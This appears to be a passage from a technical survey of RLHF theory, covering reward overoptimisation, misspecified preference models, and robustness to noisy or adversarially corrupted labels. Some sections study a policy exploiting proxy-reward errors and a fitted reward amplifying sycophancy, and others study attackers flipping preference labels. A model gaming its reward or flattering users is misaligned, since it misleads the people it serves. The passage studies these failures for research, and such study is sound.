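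Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model the answers' true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Whatever a learner does with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that its gain over the reference policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

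where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The learner can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The theory suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), since going further risks exploiting the proxy's errors for no extra gain.

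The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, it measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M, which grows slightly faster than the predicted √log M, explained 99.0%, so the data for this proxy hardly distinguish the two. On either curve, the benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly. The experiment didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning. The theory also assumes that one answer's reward carries no information about another's, which is pessimistic for a neural network that generalises.

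In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. They averaged the results over five runs. With PPO, a standard algorithm, the gold score peaked at 1.20 above its starting value, at a KL divergence of 27. With GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, it peaked at 1.27 above its starting value, at a KL divergence of 39. In both cases, the gold score fell as the KL divergence increased further.

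### Three sources of error in a measured score

A developer normally has no gold model and sees only an estimate of the penalised objective under the proxy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how far this estimate can be from the true penalised objective. The estimate uses n prompts with m outputs each. To limit noise, it also clips the log-probability ratio log(π/π_ref) of each output to between −τ and τ. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy chosen in advance, the gap is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than the sum of

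- a sampling error, (1 + 2τ/η) · [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm))],
- a reward-shift error, √C(π) · √(mean squared error of the proxy on its training data), and
- a clipping error, 1/η times the average amount that clipping removes.

When the prompts in training and use come from the same distribution, C(π) here is the average probability ratio that Huang and colleagues use to measure coverage. Otherwise, C(π) also includes a factor for the change in prompts.

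With 10,000 prompts, four outputs for each, τ = η = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.07. More prompts reduce it further but leave the other two terms unchanged. In the opening example, the mean squared error is 0.001, and C(π) is 1,000 for the policy that always gives the bad answer. The reward-shift term is therefore √1,000 · √0.001 = 1, which equals the amount by which the proxy overstates that policy's reward.

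The bound also helps set the clipping threshold, since a lower threshold reduces sampling noise but changes the objective. For these sample sizes, the best compromise clips about the most extreme 4% of the ratios. Tang and colleagues bound the error in one policy's score, not the policy's suboptimality. Their bound also depends on the proxy's mean squared error, which cannot be observed from comparisons. Choosing the policy after seeing the evaluation data adds a complexity term to the sampling error.

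### Minimising the worst plausible regret

Pessimism offers some protection if the learner knows where its reward model is uncertain. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a pessimistic score that equals the mean minus ησ²/2 when the uncertainty is normal with variance σ², and note that heavy tails make the general version unstable to estimate. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that protecting against the worst plausible reward is often too cautious. They propose minimising the worst plausible regret instead, which is the largest gap, across plausible rewards, between the chosen policy and the best policy for that reward.

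A reward function counts as plausible here if, for each prompt, its absolute differences from the proxy r̂, summed over all answers, are at most δ. If the policy π can choose any distribution over answers for each prompt, the worst case adds the whole budget δ to the single answer with the largest r̂(y) − δπ(y). That answer scores well under the proxy, but the policy seldom gives it.

Take three answers with proxy scores 1, 0.8 and 0, and let δ = 1. A policy that always gives the first answer would lose 0.8 if the second were really worth 1.8. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, so it loses at most 0.48. Maximising the worst-case reward instead splits the probability evenly between the first two answers. In general, minimising worst-case regret gives each answer below the top one a probability of (r̂(y) − t)/δ if its score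 is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise, with the remaining probability going to the top answer.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly, their policy gets at least as much true reward as the worst-case-reward policy. This is a weak reason to prefer their policy, because the greedy policy does even better when the ranking is correct. The assumption also rules out the danger, which is that the proxy ranks a rare, bad answer too high.

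Their regret bounds for a second version of the method cover that case. This version weights errors by how common each answer is in the data. If the weighted error is at most ε, maximising the worst-case reward loses at most 2ε times the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability in the data. In the opening example, this bound is about 0.002. The regret method's bound depends on how much the best policy differs from each policy that would be best under some plausible reward. This can be an advantage when all those policies are similar. In the example, however, one of them always gives the bad answer, so the bound is 2, which is more than the learner can lose.

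Minimizing worst-case regret does badly there. With an error budget of 0.001, the bad answer's plausible rewards range from 0 to 2. Never giving it and always giving it might each lose 1, so the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives it half the time. This hedges against missing a rare answer that might be excellent, whereas pessimism avoids it. A limit on the KL divergence reduces the damage by excluding policies that give the rare answer often.

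For a language model, the budget δ in the unweighted theory covers the errors on every possible string, so a realistic value would be enormous, and the exact solution would spread its probability over almost all strings. The practical algorithm instead rescales the budget to the small group of answers that the policy samples for each prompt. It adds a bonus to the proxy scores within the group and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the starting policy, on the grounds that the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from it. The inequality used to justify this choice includes an exponential of the error, averaged under the starting policy. That average is infinite if the errors are heavy-tailed.

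In the experiment with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, this algorithm reached the highest gold score.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst plausible reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

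Wang, Liu and Blanchet set the initial budget by comparing the proxy with the gold model on a pilot sample, and tuned the other settings on prompts scored by a stronger reward model. A developer without such a model would need fresh human judgments to do both, and to recognise the peak and stop there.

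## When the Bradley–Terry model of choice is wrong

The last section covered reward models that misestimate an existing true reward. The Bradley–Terry model can also be wrong about how people choose. Their choices may depend on a reward through a link function that isn't logistic, or they may choose in ways that no reward can reproduce, in which case regret measured in reward is undefined.

### A reward exists but the link is wrong

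Wang and colleagues, who built the preference-to-reward interface, prove that a learner may be unable to find the best policy if it can't tell which of two links is correct. In their example, people compare three outcomes, and the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 80%, and the first beats the third 90.3%. The logistic link fits these win rates with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A piecewise-linear link, with slope 1 for reward gaps up to 0.3 and about 0.52 beyond that, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

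Suppose one action always leads to the second outcome, while another leads to the first outcome with probability 61% and to the third with probability 39%. Under the logistic rewards, the sure outcome is better by 0.024. Under the other rewards, the gamble is better by 0.005. Both explanations predict the same labels, so more comparisons can't settle the matter. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which would make the sure outcome better under both links.)

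The loss here is small because the two links nearly agree. It is larger in the earlier example of people who always pick the better outcome. With rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1, an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 0.25 less than the middle outcome. With rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5, it is worth 0.25 more. Any learner's average losses per round in the two cases add up to 0.25, so its regret grows linearly in at least one of them.

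A wrong link does less harm when each action produces one definite output and the learner only wants the best one. Any increasing link with σ(0) = 1/2 gives the better output a win rate above 50%, so a learner with accurate win rates can rank the outputs even if it has the wrong link. With a KL penalty, the size of the reward gaps also matters. Let β be the sharpness of people's choices, so that they prefer a to b with probability σ(β(r(a) − r(b))). A learner that assumes β = 1 when β = 2 will fit rewards twice as large as the true ones, which is equivalent to doubling η. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, their rewards differ by 1 and η = 1, the learner gives the better answer 88% of the time instead of 73%. Its average reward before the penalty is higher, but it has a KL regret of 0.067 in every round.

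### When no reward fits

Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each 70% of the time. These preferences are transitive, with a first and c last, but no set of rewards can reproduce them under the Bradley–Terry model. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. If a leads b by this gap and b leads c by the same gap, then a leads c by 1.695 and should win 84.5% of the time.

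Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this mismatch into a measure of how far preferences are from any Bradley–Terry model. Let f(a, b) be the log-odds that a beats b. For three outputs, the curl is the sum around the triangle:

f(a, b) + f(b, c) + f(c, a).

If f is a difference of rewards, the curl adds each reward once and subtracts it once, so the curl is zero. Conversely, if the curl is zero for every triangle, one can fix any output y₀ and use f(y, y₀) as the reward of y. The triangle-curl I is the average squared curl over three outputs drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, apart from cases with probability zero.

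The triangle-curl limits how well any reward model can predict the labels. Excess risk is the average log loss of the best reward function in a class, minus that of the true win rates. Wills and colleagues prove that it is at most

(1/8) · (squared approximation error) + I/24.

The approximation error measures how closely the class can match the reward function whose gaps are nearest to f. If all true and fitted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess risk is also at least δ²I/6.

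Both bounds use the fact that even the best-fitting reward gaps differ from f by a mean square of I/3. The log loss has curvature at most 1/4, so an error e in the log-odds raises the loss by at most e²/8, which gives the upper bound of I/24. For the lower bound, the logistic function's slope stays above δ/2 within the permitted range, so errors in the log-odds produce errors in the predicted win rates, which increase the log loss.

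The table applies the upper bound to three outputs. The two outputs in each comparison are drawn independently and uniformly, and rewards can take any value.

| a beats b | b beats c | a beats c | Curl | Triangle-curl | Upper bound on excess risk | Actual excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.0066 | 0.0056 |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 2.54 | 1.44 | 0.060 | 0.055 |

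In the second row, the best fit predicts 64% for the neighbouring pairs and 76% for a against c, and still ranks the outputs correctly. In the third row, where preferences form a cycle, the best fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

### Why a larger model does not help

A reward model scores each output separately and compares two outputs by subtracting their scores. These differences add up to zero around every triangle of outputs, so a network of any size can't represent any of the curl. Wills and colleagues show that, for networks of depth about L and width about N, the approximation term falls at least as fast as a constant times (LN)^(−4α/m), where m is the number of inputs and α, at most 1, measures the smoothness of the target reward. A larger network doesn't change the triangle-curl term, and neither do more comparisons, though they reduce a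 separate term for sampling error.

(The approximation term may itself shrink very slowly. With 4,096 inputs and α = 1, a thousandfold increase in LN lowers the bound on it by only 0.7%.)

A richer policy class would remove the error that Gopalan and colleagues found in DPO, but when the triangle-curl is non-zero, the learner needs a different kind of model that takes both outputs as input and predicts which one will be preferred.

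Wills and colleagues also translate excess risk into a measure of accuracy, which is how often the preferred output's probability, relative to the other output's, is higher after training than under the reference policy. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √2 times the square root of the excess risk. But this doesn't bound reward regret. The preferred output may gain on the other one while both become less likely, and the measure counts trivial and serious mistakes equally.

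### What fitting recovers

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood still converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. DPO performs the same kind of projection when its policy class is too small, but when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the weights affect the result even if the reward model can give every output any score.

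If both outputs in each comparison come independently from the same distribution, there is a simple description of the result. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that, for each output y, the fitted model must predict y's average win rate correctly:

average of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) over y′ = average of P(y beats y′) over y′.

The left-hand side rises with r̂(y), so the fitted reward ranks outputs by their average win rate, which can be misleading. Suppose a beats both b and c 51% of the time, while b beats c 90% of the time. If all three are equally common, the fitted reward puts b first, although a beats every alternative. If c makes up less than 2.5% of the outputs, a comes first. The learner's choice between two good answers thus depends on how common bad answers are in the data.

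Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection in a simulation with 16 items. They took win rates that followed a Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that they no longer fit the model but had the same closest reward function. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to that function in both cases, but the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points for the original win rates and 6.6 for the altered ones. Both errors were still falling, but the gap remained.

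Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way to collect data that makes the Bradley–Terry model hold exactly, which is to draw the winning output from a distribution p₊ and the losing one independently from p₋. The reward is then log(p₊/p₋). A developer could do this by taking all the preferred answers from a strong model and all the rejected ones from a weak model. But a good fit doesn't make the reward a measure of quality. If the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, and the answers are otherwise alike, the fitted reward gives bullet points an advantage of 2.8 whether or not people like them. If someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, so Pukdee and colleagues regard such data as a warning that the model may be wrong.

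### A fitted reward that points the other way

A badly fitting choice model can even reverse the direction in which training moves a policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example with four answers to a user who holds a false belief. Answers a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the mistake. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the others.

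| Answer | Share of outputs | Against a | Against b | Against c | Against d | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | – | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% | −0.274 |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 50.9% | – | 35.6% | 98.0% | 0.024 |
| c (corrects) | 30% | 58.6% | 64.4% | – | 5.6% | 0.145 |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 87.4% | 2.0% | 94.4% | – | −0.281 |

Averaged over pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer, the log-odds favour agreement by 0.316. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, the fitted reward would favour agreement by the same amount, but it favours correction by 0.066. The average log-odds favour agreement mainly because b beats d 98% of the time, a log-odds of 3.9. The fitted reward depends on win rates instead, and the correcting answers win 52% of these comparisons.

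With η = 1, the tilted policy for the fitted reward lowers the share of agreeing answers from 60% to 58%. This is desirable, but swapping the labels "agrees" and "corrects" gives an example where training increases agreement even though the average log-odds favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the fit is good enough. Let B be the average log-odds in favour of agreement, ε the average error in the predicted win rates on the mixed pairs, and δ a lower bound on all the win rates involved, true and fitted. Then the fitted reward favours agreement by at least

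B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

In the example δ is 0.02, so ε would have to be below about 0.6 percentage points. It is actually about 17.

### How far real judgments depart from the model

The clearest evidence that people sometimes choose in cycles comes from a 1969 experiment by Tversky. He offered people pairs of gambles from a list that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Many participants chose the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours on the list and the difference in probability was hard to notice, but chose the better chance of winning when the gambles came from opposite ends. Tversky had selected the participants because they showed signs of this pattern, so his results show that cycles occur but not that they are common. Xu and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models also had non-transitive preferences when comparing other models' answers. Pooling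 the choices of people who disagree can also create cycles in a dataset, even if each person is consistent.

Counting cycles underestimates the misspecification. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 70% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but given the first two, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer A to C 84.5% of the time. Distinguishing 70% from 84.5% takes about 40 labels on the same pair. A dataset with one label per pair gives no direct estimate of any win rate, so a developer would need a second model to estimate the triangle-curl. Wills and colleagues leave building such an estimator to future work, so it remains unclear how large the triangle-curl is in the datasets that developers use.

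### Reducing the noise

One approach to misspecification is to accept the Bradley–Terry projection and try to estimate it more precisely. VRPO, a variance-reduction method from Ye and colleagues (2025), uses an auxiliary preference model that predicts win rates without having to assign rewards. The learner takes its loss on the real labels, subtracts the loss it would expect on the same pairs if the auxiliary model were right, and adds back that expected loss averaged over many new pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy also generated the original pairs, the two corrections cancel on average, even when the auxiliary model is inaccurate.

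The method reduces a source of noise that exists only under misspecification. When the Bradley–Terry model is right, the slope of the loss at the true reward averages zero on each pair separately. When it is wrong, the slope at the best fit is positive on some pairs and negative on others and averages zero only across all of them, so the estimate depends on which pairs happened to enter the dataset. An accurate auxiliary model removes most of this dependence, which reduces the part of regret that comes from limited data. With unlimited data the method converges to the same projection as before, so any regret that the projection causes remains.

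### Guarantees for ranking errors

Another reply is to prove a weaker guarantee that doesn't require a true reward in the learner's class. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study ranking error, the share of labels that the model's ordering predicts wrongly. They first show that, for some classes, no bound that holds for all distributions can convert a small excess log loss into a small ranking error. Suppose the class can order any pair of outputs correctly, but all its functions give nearly equal scores to some pair, as neural networks do for near-synonyms. A function that scores everything as zero then has almost the lowest log loss the class can achieve on that pair, but may still rank it wrongly.

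A margin avoids this. If every function in the class scores any two outputs at least γ apart, the excess ranking error is at most the excess log loss divided by γ, when both are measured against the best function for each pair. But a continuous network can't keep such a margin, because the gap between the scores of y and y′ must pass through zero as the prompt changes gradually from one that favours y to one that favours y′.

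Mohri and Zhong therefore put the margin in the loss, which becomes log(1 + e^(γ−u)) when the winner's score is u above the loser's. Any wrongly ranked pair has u ≤ 0 and a loss of at least log(1 + e^γ), so

ranking error ≤ average loss / log(1 + e^γ).

This bound holds for any labels, including cyclic ones, but it is loose when labels are noisy. If the better output wins 70% of the time on every pair, the lowest possible ranking error is 30%. With γ = 1, the bound can't fall below 84%, and even a very large margin leaves it above 60%. The bound is most useful when people nearly always agree and the model can separate the outputs widely. In experiments on two preference datasets, a version with smaller margins for similar answers did better than DPO, so margins may help in practice even where the bound is loose. But as with the accuracy measure above, a low ranking error doesn't imply low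 regret in reward.

### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

If no reward function fits the preferences, the learner can look for a policy that does well in direct comparisons. A von Neumann winner is a policy that beats every other policy at least half the time, counting ties as half. It may randomize over outputs. For example, if a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each 70% of the time, the von Neumann winner chooses each output a third of the time. Such a policy always exists because it is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a policy and the player whose output is preferred wins.

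In the four-answer example, the von Neumann winner gives c 45% of the time, b 42% and d 13%. A policy that maximises the fitted Bradley–Terry reward always gives c, which loses to d 94% of the time.

The duality gap takes the place of suboptimality. For a policy π, it is

2 · (the highest win rate of any policy against π) − 1.

The gap is zero for a von Neumann winner and 0.89 for the policy that always gives c. If the gap of a policy π is at most ε, no policy beats π more than (1 + ε)/2 of the time.

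Wang and colleagues find an approximate winner by letting two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other. In every episode each copy produces a trajectory, a person picks the better one, and the winning copy gets a reward of 1. Each copy faces an opponent that keeps changing, so the algorithm must have low regret even when an adversary chooses the rewards. If its regret over K episodes is at most C · K^(1−c), then (4C/ε)^(1/c) episodes are enough for a duality gap of ε. For S states, A actions and H steps, this comes to about

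H³S²A/ε²

episodes, up to logarithms, with one label in each. The result requires preferences to depend only on the final states, as when people judge a cleaning robot by how the kitchen looks at the end. With linear rewards and dynamics in d features, the number is d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, or 10²⁸ for d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

For preferences about whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues adapt an optimistic algorithm that searches a class of preference functions. The number of labels is of order d · log(number of functions)/ε² plus a term for learning the dynamics, where d is the eluder dimension of the class. This bound has no factor for a flat link, because the learner needs only win rates and never converts them into rewards. The class must still contain the true preference function (realizability).

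Munos and colleagues developed a similar approach for language models, called "Nash learning from human feedback", which penalizes departures from the reference policy. The penalty improves regret rates in the same way as it does for reward-based models. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves logarithmic regret with this penalty for both general preferences and the Bradley–Terry model.

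### What is lost without a reward

A general preference function has more unknowns than a reward function. With 100 outputs, the learner must estimate 4,950 win rates instead of 99 independent reward gaps, so it needs either many more labels or strong assumptions about how the win rates are related.

Win rates also don't measure how much better one output is than another. Wang and colleagues note that if a reward exists and the environment is deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest reward. This can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 80% and −10 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the risky action's outcome about 58% of the time, so the von Neumann winner always takes the risk. A learner that converged to this policy would have a duality gap of zero but would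 lose 1.2 in reward per round on average.

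## When the labels are biased or corrupted

The learner gets information about people's preferences only from recorded labels, which can be wrong even if the Bradley–Terry model describes those preferences perfectly. People may press the wrong button, favour long answers out of habit, or try to sabotage the system. Random errors with a known rate only increase the number of labels the learner needs, but an unknown bias in one direction causes a loss that more labels can't remove.

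### Random flips and systematic bias

Suppose each label flips independently with probability q. An output that should win with probability p then wins a share q + (1 − 2q)p of the recorded comparisons. If q is known, the learner can solve for p, but dividing by 1 − 2q magnifies the sampling error. For evenly matched outputs, the learner needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many for q = 10% and 25 times for q = 40%. The increase is larger for pairs with a clear winner, because their labels would otherwise hardly vary. At a reward gap of 5, flipping 10% of the labels raises the number needed about 22-fold.

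The same correction works for maximum likelihood. Let ℓ be the loss on the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss on the opposite label. The learner minimises

[(1 − q)ℓ − qℓ′] / (1 − 2q),

which, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label. In 2024 Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a de-biased objective for DPO with flipped labels. A learner that ignores the flips still ranks two outputs correctly if it has enough labels, but it underestimates the gap between them. With 10% flips, it fits a gap of 0.78 when the true gap is 1.

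Now suppose that people should prefer a short answer to a long one 52% of the time, but a bias towards length lowers the recorded share to 48%. Unbiased people who prefer the long answer 52% of the time would produce the same labels, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart. The short answer's reward is 0.08 higher than the long answer's in the first case and 0.08 lower in the second, so any learner's average losses per round in the two cases add up to 0.08. If the learner knew that the bias shifts the labels four percentage points towards the long answer, it could correct them as it does for known flips.

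### A budget for imperfect labels

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, make no assumption about the form of the errors and limit only their total size. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its own policy and a fixed reference policy. M sources, such as people or reward models, then each say which of the two trajectories is better. Let p⋆_k be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's trajectory in episode k, and p_k^m the probability that source m does. The cumulative imperfection budget ω requires

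Σ over k of |p_k^m − p⋆_k| ≤ ω for every source m.

The deviations may differ between sources and depend on everything that has happened so far. The model assumes a single ideal judge, so it doesn't fit people with different legitimate aims well. Regret here is measured in win rate against the reference policy, with wins decided by the ideal judge.

For known dynamics and a reward that is linear in d features, Shi and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

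d · (√(K/M) + ω),

up to logarithms. The first term comes from random noise in the labels and shrinks when the learner averages M independent labels. The second comes from the deviations, which averaging may not reduce because all the sources can err in the same direction. With K = 10,000, M = 4, ω = 20 and the other factors set to 1, the bound is 50 + 20 = 70.

A constant bias of 0.01 per episode gives ω = 100 over these 10,000 episodes, which raises the bound to 150. Over a million episodes, the noise term is 500 but ω is 10,000, so the bound is essentially linear in K. Even a hundred sources would reduce only the noise term. The noise term is larger than ω only when the average deviation per episode is below 1/√(KM). With four sources, this threshold is 0.005 for 10,000 episodes and 0.0005 for a million.

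The lower bound combines two examples. In the first, the labels are uncorrupted and one of d actions is better than the rest by about √(d/(KM)). This gap is too small for the learner to identify the best action reliably in K episodes, so its regret is about √(dK/M). In the second, under the true preferences, one of two actions beats the reference policy with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2, but every source labels at random with equal probability. These labels stay within the budget and give no information about which action is better, so the learner picks the worse one half the time on average and has regret ω/2. The upper and lower bounds therefore have the same dependence on K, M and ω, but not on d.

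The budget counts every departure from the ideal judge, including harmless ones. If the ideal judge prefers the better trajectory 73% of the time, a source that always prefers it deviates by 0.27 per episode. Randomly flipping 10% of the ideal judge's labels produces a deviation of 0.046 per episode on the same pair. In both cases ω and the bound grow linearly with K, although a learner that knew how the labels arose could do much better.

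When the learner must also estimate the dynamics, the bound gains a term of order √(H²d_P³K), where H is the number of steps and d_P the number of features that describe the dynamics. Adding more sources doesn't reduce this term, because each episode still provides one new trajectory from the learner's policy. With H = d_P = 10 and K = 10,000, the term is about 32,000, which is more than the learner could lose in total.

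### Weighting, optimism and filtering

The algorithm needs a way to stop a few bad labels from distorting the fit. A wrong label does most damage when earlier labels say little about the comparison, because the fit then relies heavily on it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, dealt with this problem for numerical rewards by giving less weight to observations with high uncertainty. For features x_k, the weight is

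w_k = min{1, a/u_k}, where u_k = √(x_kᵀ V_k⁻¹ x_k).

Here, a is a threshold and V_k is the weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ from earlier rounds, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. For example, with a single feature that always equals 1, a = 0.1 and V₁ = 1, the first observation gets a weight of 0.1. The weights rise as evidence accumulates and reach 1 after about 180 observations.

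Errors that total C can then shift the fitted weights by at most aC, measured in the norm of V_k. Setting a = √d/C makes this bound √d, which is about the same as the effect of ordinary noise. The regret is at most of order √d times the sum of the uncertainties u_k. Rounds with full weight contribute about √(dK) to that sum, and rounds with reduced weight contribute about d/a = C√d. Multiplying by √d gives a regret bound of order d√K + dC. If all rounds had full weight, the errors could shift the fit by about C instead of √d, and the same calculation would give a term of order C√(dK).

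Shi and colleagues adapt these weights to comparisons. For each policy, their learner estimates how often that policy would beat the reference policy, then adds bonuses for uncertainty about people's judgments and about the dynamics. It runs the policy with the highest total. The learner has to score whole policies because the labels concern whole trajectories, and the theorem assumes an oracle finds the highest-scoring policy.

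The last component filters the past comparisons to keep the bonuses simple enough to analyse. A comparison's importance is the largest share it could contribute to the weighted squared difference between two functions in the class. The learner keeps more important comparisons with higher probability, and counts a comparison kept with probability p as 1/p comparisons, so the totals are right on average.

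In the general version of the theorem, this approximation adds about HKs to the regret bound, where s is an accuracy the developer chooses. To keep this term below √K, s must be at most 1/(H√K). The filter keeps each comparison with probability of about its importance divided by s², capped at 1. Since the average importance is at least 1/K, the filter keeps a typical comparison with certainty when s is this small. Discarding much of the history requires a larger s, which increases the regret bound.

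### The cost of naive pooling

A simpler learner would pool all the labels, weight them equally and allow only for random noise. Shi and colleagues state that on some problem such a learner has regret of at least about min{ω√K, K}, or 2,000 in the earlier example, compared with the bound of 70 for their method. Their proof relies on earlier work on corrupted rewards for its decisive step and does not construct the errors that cause the regret. A similar term appears in the work of He and colleagues, but only as an upper bound, for a learner that widens its confidence region to allow for the errors.

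A small example shows that naive pooling can lose this much. Let K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 20 again. The reference policy takes action A, which therefore wins 50% of the time, while action B should win 90%. The first ten times the learner tries B, all four sources prefer A. This uses 9 of each source's budget of 20. After these 40 labels, all against B, an ordinary confidence interval puts B's win rate well below 50%. The learner never tries B again and loses 0.4 in almost every episode, or about 4,000 in total. A learner that allowed for a total deviation of 20 would keep trying B, because deviations of that size could explain the ten bad results.

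Methods that protect against corrupted labels can do worse when the labels are clean. In the simulations in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021), which used numerical rewards, a weighted method designed for an unknown amount of corruption did worse than two simpler methods when there was no corruption, but much better than the other baselines once the total corruption reached 180.

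### When the total error is unknown

The weights and bonuses depend on ω, which the learner can't observe, so Shi and colleagues let the developer supply an upper limit instead. If the true ω is below this limit, the regret bound holds with the limit in place of ω. Otherwise, the theorem gives no guarantee. A higher limit is more likely to exceed the true ω, but it loosens the bound even when no labels are corrupted.

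He et al. prove that every learner faces such a trade-off. If a learner's regret without corruption is at most R, its regret is linear on some problem once the total corruption reaches about R/d. For a learner with the best possible rate, d√K, this threshold is about √K. That is an average corruption of about 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds, but only 0.001 over a million.

Their result also covers a reward model that is off by up to ζ in each of K rounds, since the total error is then at most ζK. The resulting bound contains the term dζK, while Lattimore and colleagues' methods for misspecified rewards achieve √d · ζK. With d = 100 features, protecting against arbitrary errors makes the misspecification term ten times larger than necessary.

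### An adversary who flips labels

Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees the two outputs and the true label before deciding whether to flip it. If the adversary flips at most C labels in T rounds and the learner knows C, their weighted learner has a regret of order

κd · (√T + C),

up to logarithms, where κ is the largest inverse slope of the link. They prove a matching lower bound using links that are equally flat at every reward gap. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they measure regret in reward, so the flat link matters.

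The logistic link is steep when two outputs are similar in quality, and a refined version of the algorithm uses this to remove κ from the √T term. κ remains in the term with C because the adversary can flip labels on comparisons with large reward gaps, where the link is flat. At a reward gap of 10, flipping one label in a thousand lowers the better output's win rate from 99.995% to about 99.9%, so the learner would estimate the gap as 6.9.

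### Corruption in a fixed dataset

With fixed data, the level of corruption is the fraction ε of comparisons that someone has altered. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal et al., 2024) assumes that an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and then change the labels, the trajectories or both in this fraction of the comparisons. Most of its bounds have the form g(ε) + c/√N for N comparisons, so collecting more data of the same kind reduces only the second term.

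Some floor on regret is unavoidable, because altering 2% of the labels on a pair can turn a 51% win rate into 49% and reverse the apparent ranking. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can also choose every label on a pair that makes up 1% of the dataset. The damage from a given ε therefore depends on coverage.

Mandal and colleagues first fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which searches for the reward weights and the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. The algorithm fits the weights, keeps the comparisons they explain best, and repeats until the likelihood hardly improves. If the attacker may have altered trajectories as well, the algorithm first removes outliers. Trimming removes labels that look implausible, so it can miss altered labels that look ordinary.

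Under weaker coverage, the learner also builds a set of plausible rewards and chooses its policy pessimistically. The table shows how the floor depends on ε when all other factors are 1.

| What the data must cover | Floor | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | about ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The feature differences of the target policy, and its average features in a stronger sense | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
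| The feature differences of the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

The last two rows differ because of how the algorithm searches for the worst plausible reward. The search depends on how the best achievable value changes with the reward weights, which is given by the average features of the best policy. Under the stronger condition, the algorithm can estimate those features directly from the corrupted data. Otherwise it must infer them from small differences between value estimates, which magnifies the errors in those estimates.

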